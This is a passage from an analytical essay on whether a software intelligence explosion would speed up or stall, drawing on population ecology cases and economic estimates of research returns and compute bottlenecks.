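In Hutchinson's equation, a growth rate r of 2 a year and a delay τ of six months give rτ = 1, and the population overshoots its carrying capacity, swings around it and settles. Quadrupling r raises rτ to 4, far above the stability threshold of 1.57, and the population goes through large cycles that never end. A negative loop becomes unstable as it speeds up, unlike a positive loop, which gains less and less from added speed.

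Algorithmic efficiency is unlikely to rise and crash in this way, because companies rarely lose ideas. The number of running copies also cannot exceed what the chips can support. Investment is more likely to overshoot, though neither Ord nor Burtsev models it. Companies order data centres years in advance, partly because of past progress, and might keep adding capacity after returns fall. Spending and the number of running copies could then drop sharply.

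### How far away the ceiling might be

Silicon chips, neural networks and training data account for three of the six possible ceilings that Ord lists. The data may be especially short of knowledge that people do not put into words. His other three are:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict every chaotic system.
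- Resources are finite. The solar system has only one star, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
- The AI that starts the process may have flaws that stop it before it gets near any other limit.

Ord warns that different intelligence explosions could end at different levels, though people who discuss them often assume that an explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence.

AI may be able to raise the ceiling set by training data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that companies now get high-quality data largely from people, and that AI would have to produce its own once it surpassed humans. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion but not stop it, because reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, can already produce data of superhuman quality. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026),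 a research survey, concludes more cautiously that current systems can refine themselves only up to a bound unless they get new data, compute or contact with the outside world. The two positions are compatible if AI can test its work against something external, such as whether a program runs.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate how far software can improve before reaching its limits in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They begin with the human brain, which by one estimate performs about 10^24 computing operations during a lifetime of learning. They suppose that training the first AI able to do all AI research will take about 10^28 operations, or 10,000 times as many. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the gap at two to six orders of magnitude.

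Human learning is probably far from the limit too. The brain has around 10^14 connections but, assuming it takes in one piece of data a second, gets only about a billion pieces in 30 years. By a rule of thumb for language models, that is far too little data for a network of its size. A smaller network with more data might match the brain with up to 100,000 times less computation. AI could also learn from better teaching material, use algorithms that biology rules out and share information directly between copies. Davidson and Houlden multiply their guesses for these gains and get 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, then lower the top figure to 10, partly because some gains may overlap.

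Adding the two gaps puts the limits 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated AI researcher. Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this is equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. The estimate goes far beyond any recorded improvement, since even the 700-fold gain since 2019 that Cunningham and colleagues report is less than three orders of magnitude.

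Davidson and Houlden also have to assume how progress slows on the way to the limit. In their model, the returns to software research fall by the same amount with every doubling of software and reach zero at the limit. Their central estimate for the starting returns is 1.2, so progress stops accelerating after a sixth of the doublings between the start and the limit. The slowdown starts early, as in a theta-logistic population with a small θ. They acknowledge that returns could instead fall much sooner, or stay high until the last order of magnitude, which would be more like a large θ.

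Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They assume that this makes software progress between two and 32 times as fast, with a central estimate of eight. They also assume that compute stays fixed from then on and that people never pause the work to check it. They find a probability of about 60 per cent that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. Allowing for retraining changes these figures by a percentage point or two.

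Two of the model's assumptions push its results in opposite directions. Holding compute fixed makes an explosion look smaller than it might be, because companies would probably keep buying chips. But the model sets the elasticity of substitution between AI labour and experiment compute at 1, so a shortage of experiment compute never caps research output. With a lower elasticity, progress would slow sooner. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, writing for METR (2026), do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

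A minimum training time could take effect well before AI reached these limits. Suppose returns stay high enough that the pace doubles with every six doublings of software. Training runs would then shrink from 90 days to 30 after software had improved about 700-fold, and to a single day after nearly 12 orders of magnitude. A one-month minimum could therefore restrain growth while software was still far from its limits, but if runs can shrink to a day, software might reach its limits first.

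## What records of real populations show about limits

Growth curves with very different endings can look alike for a long time, so a forecaster often has to choose one before there is enough data to tell them apart. Two well-known forecasts of human population both failed, although one used a curve with no ceiling and the other used a curve with a fixed ceiling.

### A forecast of infinity

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that animals which cannot communicate mostly compete, whereas people can form coalitions against nature. A larger human population might therefore grow faster. The curve that best fitted the estimates was

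N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. It typically missed the estimates by about 7 per cent. On this curve each doubling takes about half the time that is left, and N becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. The fit put the margin of error at five and a half years. The table compares the formula with the population figures in Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. Growth rates are yearly averages over the following decade.

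| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Growth, formula | Growth, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1950 | 2.43 billion | 2.52 billion | 1.38% | 1.82% |
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.02 billion | 1.60% | 2.02% |
| 1970 | 3.28 billion | 3.69 billion | 1.92% | 1.86% |
| 1980 | 3.97 billion | 4.45 billion | 2.38% | 1.81% |
| 1990 | 5.03 billion | 5.33 billion | | |

Population growth peaked in the 1960s and fell below the formula's prediction in the 1970s. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that the population itself was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. For October 2025, the formula gave about 166 billion people, while the United Nations data in DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025) gave 8.25 billion.

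A quarter of a century after population growth had started to slow, anyone who checked only the number of people would still have thought the forecast was doing well. Similarly, AI capabilities could keep reaching milestones on or ahead of schedule years after their growth rate had peaked.

The close fit was also weak evidence for the date. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve with its singularity around 2100 fits reasonably well too, at least by eye.

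### More people, more ideas, fewer children

Von Foerster and his colleagues' formula had no economic model behind it. Kremer supplied one with two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the population. The second is that technology limits how many people the land can feed, so the population grows whenever technology improves. Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size.

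Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more population growth a year, and population size accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. He also found that, among societies that had no contact with one another, those with more land, and so more people at the start, had faster technological change.

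Growth accelerates more easily in a human population than in a population of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips, although this history is sometimes read as a precedent for AI. Kremer puts land's share of output at no more than about a third, which implies that a 1 per cent improvement in technology can feed at least 3 per cent more people. Under Jones's research equation, human population growth then accelerates whenever λ/β exceeds about a third. With fixed chips, a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency supports only 1 per cent more AI researchers, so λ/β has to exceed 1 for their growth to accelerate.

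Kremer's illustrative figures give a λ/β of 2, but he used population growth to measure growth in research effort. This would make the ratio too high if the number of researchers grew faster than the population.

Growth has since slowed to 0.83 per cent a year, according to the United Nations figures in StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* (2026). It slowed mainly because people had fewer children, not because of famine or disease, since life expectancy rose from 46 years in 1950 to almost 74 in 2026. The world average is now 2.25 births per woman, as NBC News (2024) reports. Von Foerster and his colleagues had calculated that growth would stop if families averaged slightly more than two children. They expected this to require deliberate control of the birth rate, which they thought would be extraordinarily difficult.

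In the fuller version of Kremer's model, a negative feedback slows population growth. The population can grow only so fast, so accelerating technology eventually outpaces it and incomes rise. Above a certain income, people choose smaller families. The 1960 formula had no such term, and the data before 1958 could hardly have suggested one, since growth was still speeding up. Kremer added it three decades after the growth rate peaked, when he already knew that growth had slowed.

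The case of birth rates shows that a loop can slow while its material inputs are still growing, because the people in it start to make different choices. Birth rates have no direct counterpart in a data centre, but nobody could predict a feedback like this by counting chips and power stations.

Forecasters also keep revising the limit. The United Nations (2024) expects the world population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and its projection for 2100 is 700 million lower than the one it published a decade earlier.

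### A ceiling that the population passed

Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed made the opposite mistake in 1920. They had arrived at Verhulst's logistic equation independently, and they fitted it to the United States censuses from 1790 to 1910, which gave a ceiling of 197 million. The curve stayed close to the census counts for 20 years. In *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940) found that it had missed the 1930 count by 0.25 per cent and the 1940 count by 3.7 per cent. Because the 1940 count was lower than the curve predicted, they fitted a new one, which reduced the ceiling to 184 million.

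The table sets both curves beside the census counts in Texas A&M's *U.S. Population Data*, all in millions.

| Year | Census | Curve from data to 1910 | Curve from data to 1940 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1930 | 122.8 | 122.4 | 120.1 |
| 1940 | 131.7 | 136.3 | 132.8 |
| 1950 | 151.3 | 148.7 | 143.8 |
| 1960 | 179.3 | 159.2 | 153.0 |
| 1970 | 203.2 | 167.9 | 160.4 |
| 2000 | 281.4 | 184.7 | 174.3 |

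The population passed both ceilings in the 1960s. The newer curve, with 30 more years of data, did worse. In that curve, the slow growth of the 1930s counted as a step towards the ceiling, but that was the decade of the Depression, and a baby boom followed. When Texas A&M fitted a logistic to all the counts up to 2000, the ceiling was 443 million.

Pearl also made a forecast for the world. Time's *Flattened Population* reports his estimate that the population, already about 2.1 billion at the time, would level off at 2.6 billion in about 160 years. By Kremer's figures, it passed 2.6 billion in the 1950s.

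Early data provide very little information about K, because a logistic curve starts out almost exponential. The statistician Udny Yule described this resemblance in a 1925 address, which *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997) reprints in part.

A small error in the measured growth rate distorts an estimate of the ceiling much more when the population is far below it. Suppose a hypothetical country has a true ceiling of 200 million and grows by 3.1 per cent a year when almost empty. A forecaster draws a straight line from that starting rate through the current measured rate, and takes the population at which the line reaches zero growth as the ceiling. At 20 million people, the true growth rate is 2.79 per cent. Measuring it 0.2 percentage points too low gives a ceiling of 122 million, and measuring it 0.2 points too high gives 564 million. At 150 million people,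 the same errors give 184 and 219 million.

In 1910 the United States had 92 million people, less than half the ceiling of the curve that Pearl and Reed fitted. All their data came from before the point where yearly additions start to shrink, which the curve placed in about 1914.

The other problem is that K can change. Pearl and Reed always said that their curve would hold only without a "serious or cataclysmic alteration" in the conditions of growth. This caveat protects the theory but makes the forecast much less useful, because nobody knew in 1920 which conditions would change. Such a forecast would be even harder to rely on for AI, where new chips and training methods alter the conditions every few months.

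### Reindeer on St Matthew Island

Neither forecast involved a population that overshot its limit. The standard example of overshoot comes from St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, where the United States Coast Guard released 29 reindeer in 1944. The island had no wolves and a thick mat of lichen, the reindeer's main winter food. The biologist David Klein visited three times and published his findings in a 1968 paper, which Lee (2023) reprints in *Note to File*.

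| Summer | Reindeer | Per square mile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1944 | 29 | 0.2 |
| 1957 | 1,350 | 10.5 |
| 1963 | 6,000 | 46.9 |
| 1966 | 42 | 0.3 |

An earlier study had concluded that reindeer range could safely support at most 16 to 18 animals per square mile. By 1963 the lichen was almost gone from the winter pastures, and adult females weighed 38 per cent less than in 1957. Nearly the whole herd starved in the winter of 1963–64, when nearby weather stations recorded their deepest snow in 20 years. Only one of the 42 survivors was male, and he was probably infertile. The last female died in 1981, according to USGS's *The Rise and Fall of St. Matthew Reindeer*.

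Klein blamed the crash on the combination of overgrazing, poor condition and snow. In 2005 Miller, Barry and Calvert, in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*, argued that the snow would have killed the herd anyway. They found that there were about 60 calves to 100 cows in both 1957 and 1963, and that Klein saw a fall in this ratio because he used the wrong sample. They also cited caribou on Bathurst Island in Arctic Canada, whose numbers fell by 83 per cent in one winter even though there was less than one animal per ten square miles.

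That example proves that a crash can happen without crowding, but crowding may still have contributed to this one. Klein noted that reindeer on St Paul Island, about 250 miles away, survived the same winter well. But nobody recorded the snow or ice on St Matthew itself, so the argument can't be settled, and the island is weaker evidence for overshoot than its fame suggests.

The growth rate gave almost no warning, whichever explanation is right. Klein estimated that growth slowed from 29 per cent a year in 1957 to 17 per cent in 1963, but his counts imply an average of 28 per cent over those six years. The lichen and the animals' weight did show signs of trouble. Lichen grows so slowly that the herd was eating decades of accumulated growth, and by 1987 only a tenth of the lichen had grown back.

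AI companies also draw on an accumulated store when they train models on text that people wrote over many years. Progress could stay fast until such a store was nearly used up, so the amount left would be a better warning than the pace of progress. Even reindeer herds do not usually collapse suddenly. Klein mentions one on South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, that settled at about 4,000.

### Thousands of populations at once

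Single cases can mislead, so ecologists have also looked for density dependence in large collections of population counts. Brook and Bradshaw (2006), in *Strength of Evidence for Density Dependence in Abundance Time Series*, compared models with and without it for 1,198 species. Density dependence was common, and the evidence for it was stronger where the counts covered more generations. Ten years of counts may cover dozens of generations of insects but only a few of a long-lived mammal.

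If growth usually slows while a population is still far below its limit, the slowdown should give early warning of that limit. Sibly, Barker and colleagues (2005) reported this pattern in 1,780 population series in *On the Regulation of Populations of Mammals, Birds, Fish, and Insects*. Growth rates fell steeply while populations were still small and then more gradually, as in a theta-logistic model with a low θ. A published reply, *Comment on "On the Regulation of Populations of Mammals, Birds, Fish, and Insects"*, objected that the estimates looked biased and that the fitted models could not produce the swings seen in real populations.

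Clark, Brook and colleagues (2010), in *The theta‐logistic is unreliable for modelling most census data*, doubted the equation itself. A little algebra shows one way it can go wrong. When N is close to K, the proportional growth rate is approximately

rθ(1 − N/K)

so counts from a population near its ceiling reveal only r multiplied by θ. A population with r = 0.4 and θ = 0.25 behaves there almost exactly like one with r = 0.1 and θ = 1. At a tenth of K, however, the first grows by 17.5 per cent a year and the second by 9 per cent. Data from near the ceiling therefore can't show how early the slowdown began, just as early data can't show where the ceiling is.

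Counting errors can also make a population seem to grow when it is small and shrink when it is large, as it would under density dependence. If a herd always has 1,000 animals but someone counts 900 one year and 1,000 the next, it seems to have grown by 11 per cent from a low number. If the counts are 1,100 and then 1,000, it seems to have shrunk from a high one. Jonas Knape and Perry de Valpine allowed for such errors when they reanalysed 627 series in 2012. They still found density dependence in at least 45 per cent, but in many of these it was weak and hard to detect.

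Kremer faced the same bias when he used rough estimates of ancient populations. It worked against his claim that larger populations grow faster, which makes his result more credible. For AI, the bias would favour the conclusion that progress is slowing, because a lucky benchmark score for one model makes the next model's improvement look smaller.

More data may not settle how strongly populations tend to return to equilibrium. *Weak signals, strong debates* (2024) separates density dependence, the short-term tendency to return, from regulation, the long-term tendency. It argues that the strength of regulation will stay uncertain, partly because ecologists have repeatedly changed their minds about it. Economists have a similar dispute over whether a shock to a country's output fades or lasts. Long research with sophisticated methods has produced no consensus, and both fields have much longer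 records to study than AI does.

### Bacteria that keep improving

Animal counts measure the number of individuals, but the self-improvement loop also changes how capable each one is. Richard Lenski's experiment with the gut bacterium *E. coli* is a closer comparison. In 1988 he started 12 populations from the same ancestor. Each day the experiment runs, researchers move a little of every population to fresh sugar solution. The team also freezes samples, so it can thaw the ancestor and make it compete with its descendants. Fitness is the descendants' growth rate in that competition divided by the ancestor's.

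Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski analysed 50,000 generations in 2013. Fitness rose quickly at first and then more and more slowly, but a power law, which has no ceiling, fitted the data better than a curve with one. When they fitted both curves to the earlier generations only, the power law predicted later fitness well, while the curve with a ceiling underestimated it.

By the end the bacteria grew about 70 per cent faster than their ancestor. Under the fitted power law, each further doubling of the number of generations adds roughly 7 per cent, so improvement slows but never stops, as in Jones's equation with a constant staff. Wiser and his colleagues explain this pattern partly by diminishing returns, since a helpful mutation adds less to a bacterium that is already well adapted.

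The experiment is good evidence that shrinking gains need not mean a nearby limit, even in a very simple environment that hardly changes. It can't rule out a distant limit, and no bacterium can divide infinitely fast. It is also a poor guide to the speed of AI progress, because mutations are random, while AI researchers can choose what to try next.

### Good catches from a shrinking stock

A measure of progress may itself hide the shortage, as can happen in fisheries. Officials often judge the size of a fish stock from the catch per boat per day, expecting it to fall as fish become scarcer. It may not fall for the many species that live in shoals, because boats can find shoals with sonar. Suppose a sea holds 100 shoals and a boat can catch ten tonnes a day once it finds one. With 20 shoals left, the stock has fallen by 80 per cent, but a boat that can still find a shoal every day catches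 ten tonnes as before.

As the northern cod off Newfoundland declined, the remaining fish bunched together, so commercial trawlers kept up good catch rates in the 1980s. Then the stock collapsed, and Canada closed the fishery in 1992.

Research could follow the same course if good ideas can be depleted like fish. As AI got better at searching, it could keep finding improvements at a steady rate while the easy ones were running out, and progress would then drop abruptly. The comparison fails if each discovery makes others possible, because catching a fish does not lead to more fish.

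Fisheries scientists avoid the problem by trawling at randomly chosen places with the same kind of net every year. An AI company could similarly give the same automated researcher the same computing budget every year, start it from the company's latest methods, and count the improvements it finds.

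## What past research statistics say about diminishing returns

A research field can keep progressing at a steady pace while good ideas get scarcer, so economists look for this scarcity by comparing the pace of progress with the effort behind it. The best-known comparison, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), defines research productivity as the growth rate of whatever researchers want to improve, divided by the number of researchers.

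The main example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35 per cent a year. That rate held fairly steady for nearly half a century, but the research effort of chip companies and their equipment suppliers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity so defined, as growth per unit of effort, fell to an eighteenth of its starting level, or by 6.8 per cent a year. Effort is measured as research spending divided by the average pay of graduates, so it includes equipment as well as people, and a less talented researcher on a lower salary counts for less.

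Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in almost every area they studied. Research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for cancer and heart disease. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

Some researchers question whether a shortage of ideas explains the fall in research productivity. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes work by Teresa Fort and four co-authors, who used more than four decades of company data to separate how research spending leads to ideas from how ideas lead to growth. If companies find as many ideas as before but grow less from each, research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it falls even though ideas are no harder to find. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might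 ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find*, which argues against them, still calls Moore's law perhaps their most compelling evidence. The distinction between finding ideas and turning them into growth also matters less for chips, where output is a count of transistors rather than a company's sales.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

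Falling research productivity implies only that β, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find, is above zero. Whether AI researchers could outrun that difficulty depends on λ/β. When output and research input both grow at steady rates, Jones's equation implies that

λ/β = growth rate of output / growth rate of research input

For chips, λ/β is 0.35/0.068, or about 5, which means chip density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. The ratio was far above 1 even though research productivity fell 18-fold. It is much lower for the economy as a whole, where research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year. Even if economic productivity had grown by 2 per cent a year, λ/β would be below a half.

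Tadepalli's estimate for AI comes from the same division. In continuous rates, where 0.92 stands for 2.5-fold growth a year, efficiency grew at 0.92 and research staff at 0.86, which gives

0.92/0.86 = 1.07

This ratio is only just above the threshold of 1. If efficiency actually grew 2.2-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, the ratio would be 0.92.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call dividing efficiency growth by staff growth the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. It can be very inaccurate when research effort has recently boomed, because progress takes time to catch up. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so the true ratio, λ/β, is 1.2. For many years staff has grown at a rate of 0.25 and efficiency at 0.30. Then staff growth jumps to 0.86. Efficiency growth will eventually reach 1.03, but after three years it has only reached 0.68, and its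 average over those years is 0.49. An economist who divided 0.49 by 0.86 would get 0.57 and wrongly conclude that AI researchers could not sustain an acceleration. After a sudden slowdown in hiring, the method would instead overestimate the ratio.

The leading AI companies have added staff very quickly since late 2022, so this bias may well affect current estimates. The bias is smaller when λ is large, because progress then responds faster to new staff.

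The alternative is to fit Jones's equation to a series of measurements. The equation has three unknown constants, so this takes measurements of efficiency at four or more dates, and further ones to allow for luck. Erdil and colleagues found that estimates of λ/β differ substantially depending on whether researchers who work at the same time are assumed to share their luck or to succeed and fail independently.

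Erdil and colleagues also report that often no available measure of research input predicts progress better than the assumption that research input has no effect, which is the least a useful measure should do. This can happen even if research does drive progress, because when effort and efficiency both rise smoothly for years, a plain time trend fits the record about as well as a count of researchers.

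### Estimates for software

Tadepalli collects the main published estimates of λ/β for software. Two come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), who estimated returns for language models and computer vision using the number of published papers to measure research input. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives only a range. Davidson and Houlden used their estimate to simulate how large an explosion could be.

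| Field | Source | Data and method | λ/β | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Erdil and colleagues | Detailed record of one program's efficiency, statistical fit | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | Paper counts and average efficiency growth | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | Paper counts and average efficiency growth | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
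| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | Earlier estimates for the field, adjusted by judgement | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Several fields | Forethought | Growth of efficiency divided by growth of inputs | none given | 1 to 4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but three of the five ranges include values both above and below 1. Chess has by far the best data, because the open-source program Stockfish has a long public record of updates, and anyone can test how much less computation a newer version needs to play at the same level. Chess also has the lowest estimate. For language models and vision, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume that efficiency grew steadily.

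Chess may still be a poor guide to AI research. Stockfish's biggest jump came in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. Most of the progress in neural networks came from people who were not working on chess, so a count of chess programmers leaves them out.

### Why the estimates differ

One reason is that researchers measure efficiency in different ways. Some track how much computation a model needs to reach a fixed score on a given test. Others fit a model of performance to many systems and estimate one average rate of improvement. Erdil and colleagues find neither method fully satisfactory. A single number doesn't show whether an advance saves far more computation in a large training run than in a small one, or whether it helps with a narrow test but not a broad one.

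The estimate of λ/β depends even more on the scale used to measure output. Suppose a chess program rated 3,000 Elo gains 50 points a year, while research effort grows at a rate of 0.2. If output is measured by the rating, it grows by 1.7 per cent a year, and λ/β is about 0.08. But if each 50-point gain also halves the computation needed to play at a given level, the same progress measured by computation is a growth rate of 0.69, and λ/β is about 3.5. Computation is the more relevant scale for a software intelligence explosion, because halving the computation each automated researcher needs doubles the number a company can run.

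A count of researchers depends on whose work is included, so Bloom and colleagues tried several measures for Moore's law. The last column below divides 35 per cent by the growth rate of each measure.

| Research included | Rise in effort, 1971 to 2014 | λ/β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the semiconductor part of each company's research, judged by its patents | 8-fold | 7.3 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 5.1 |
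| All research by specialist chip companies, part of that by conglomerates | 26-fold | 4.6 |
| Only Intel's semiconductor research | 347-fold | 2.6 |

Intel accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its own research effort grew much faster than the effort that produced Moore's law. Estimates based on the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic could also overstate the growth in research effort, because these companies started small and have drawn heavily on outside work. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip some layers of a network and came from computer vision. If research outside the companies has grown more slowly than research inside them, an estimate based on company staff will underestimate λ/β.

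Spending is also an imperfect measure of research input. When companies compete for a limited number of good researchers, pay rises, and doubling the budget buys less than double the research. Bloom and colleagues adjust for graduate pay, which removes some of this effect, but Erdil and colleagues doubt that it removes all of it.

### Counting compute as an input

Counting compute is enough by itself to move an estimate across the threshold. Ho and Whitfill made a second calculation from figures for OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT. Staff grew at a rate of about 0.85 a year and spending on compute at about 1.3, while the efficiency of language models improved at about 1.1. If people are the only input, λ/β is 1.1/0.85, or 1.29. But compute takes about two thirds of the research budget, so a fairer measure of input gives it two thirds of the weight:

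0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

After this step, research input grows faster than efficiency, so λ/β falls to 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. The same step lowers Tadepalli's estimate from 1.07 to 0.8.

Using these estimates to predict a software intelligence explosion requires a second, larger downward adjustment. Companies increased staff and compute together in the past, but only AI labour grows in the explosion scenario. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1, a 1 per cent rise in labour alone raises research input by only a third of 1 per cent, so λ/β has to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. Every central estimate in the table of software estimates is below 3. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, for instance, falls from 1.89 to 0.63 when multiplied by a third, and the adjusted figure would have to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate.

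This deduction is too large if better algorithms also stretch the fixed stock of experiment compute, and too small if σ is below 1.

### Four laboratories and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ directly for AI research. They used 27 yearly observations in total, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

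Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips per employee. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions will not change its mix at all. For a company that keeps its costs as low as possible, the relationship is

log(research compute per employee) = σ × log(wage / price of compute) + constant

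Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means that companies use six times as much compute per employee when wages double relative to the price of compute. Compute and labour would then substitute easily for each other, and the condition for an explosion would be λ/β > 1, with no deduction for compute.

Whitfill and Wu's second version accounts for the growing size of models. It assumes that researchers need experiments close to the scale of the largest current model, so the relevant input is research compute divided by training compute. They estimate σ at −0.10 in this version. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are worthless without extra large experiments. With σ below 1, their model produces an explosion on fixed hardware only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms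 improve. They consider this fairly implausible, because progress would then explode even with a constant human staff.

The two versions produce opposite results because the price of compute and the price of a large experiment moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A unit of computation became much cheaper, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as one would expect if chips can replace people. But models grew so fast that a full-scale experiment became more expensive. If companies could have replaced such experiments with researchers, they should have spent a smaller share of their budgets on them, but that share did not fall.

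Several weaknesses in the data affect both versions. The headcounts don't separate researchers from sales and office staff. Many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company used in some years. They repeated the analysis with various changes, and the contradiction remained each time.

The most serious problem is that they had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues' figure for that year, with only about a tenth of compute going to final training runs, suggests that research used more compute than training. An error in the ratio would be harmless if the true ratio stayed the same, because it would only change the constant in the equation, but a ratio that changed over the decade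 could distort both results.

The assumption is especially damaging to the second version, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of full-scale experiments a company can run never changes, so the data contain no variation in the input whose importance the calculation is meant to measure. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the fit looks almost perfect.

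The first version has better data, but if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should have changed σ little. Instead, the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. This drop is a reason to doubt the first version, but it doesn't establish the second, since an extra variable can make a misspecified calculation worse. All four companies bought cheaper compute and trained larger models in the same years, so their histories can't be used to separate the two effects. Whitfill and Wu's result is best read as a reason not to assume any particular value of σ.

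### Naam's case for a weak loop

The technology writer Ramez Naam has made the most prominent recent argument that diminishing returns already outweigh the gains from AI self-improvement. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarises the supporting points: AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, according to OpenAI's data; each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before; faster progress will take exponentially more compute and money; and there was no sign yet that progress was speeding up.

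METR's later finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled counts against the last of these points. Naam also warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

In November 2026, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found, as Smith reports, that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it required more research spending than the last. They also estimated a model of the loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

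Rising research input per unit of progress is weaker evidence of diminishing returns than it seems, because it depends on the unit. Suppose research input and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year. Measured by efficiency, returns are constant and λ/β is 1. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the benchmark scale that Cunningham and colleagues use, the same progress adds about seven points a year, so each seven-point gain takes three times as much research input as the one before. In the standard model with AI doing all the research, this case is exactly on the borderline for acceleration, although the index makes returns look severely diminishing.

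This objection doesn't refute Naam's estimate of the whole loop. The loop runs from better algorithms to more capable AI and back to better algorithms, so it starts and ends with the same quantity. Stretching the capability scale makes the first link look stronger and the second look weaker by the same proportion, so their product does not change. If Naam's estimate is wrong, the error has to be in the measurements or in the assumption that the measured values will stay the same.

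The estimates differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, which relies on Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity, puts the loop short of the threshold by a factor of less than two. On their scale, a shortfall of five to ten times would mean that 16 points of progress had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, instead of four times. Both estimates could be measuring something real, since an engineer who writes code four times as fast may still wait just as long for chips. Smith, who published Naam's essay, remains agnostic because the case rests on so many assumptions.

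### From human researchers to AI researchers

Even a perfect estimate of λ/β would describe research by people, and λ may carry over to AI less well than β. The exponent β depends largely on the subject, because once the easy improvements to a training method are gone, they are gone for people and AI alike. But λ, which accounts for duplicated work, depends heavily on who is doing the research.

Copies of one AI model might duplicate one another's work more than people do, because they have the same knowledge and tend to have the same ideas. But they might duplicate less, since they can share results instantly and in full. A company that hires more people eventually has to accept less talented ones, whereas the thousandth copy of a model is as good as the first. Economists have not agreed on λ even for people. Bloom and colleagues set it to 1 in their main calculations, and mention that Kremer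 considered values above 1 because researchers might help one another.

The data also cover a limited range. Economists developed Jones's equation for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year. Even the AI companies, whose staff has more than doubled each year, have never had the hundredfold or thousandfold increase in researchers that automation could bring. An exponent that fits the slower growth may not fit an increase that large.

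AI researchers could also be better than human researchers, not just more numerous. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, compares AI research with mathematics. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2026 a model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Nobody could have predicted this from the number of theorems human mathematicians proved per year. Patel expects the same in AI research, because there too AI can practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers.

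The comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat an AI researcher as one more human, but it is less convincing about speed. A computer can often check a proof with little computation, while a company may have to train a model to find out whether a new training method works. Past statistics don't clearly show how far a brilliant researcher could manage without such training runs.

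## What experiments show about algorithms, compute and automated research

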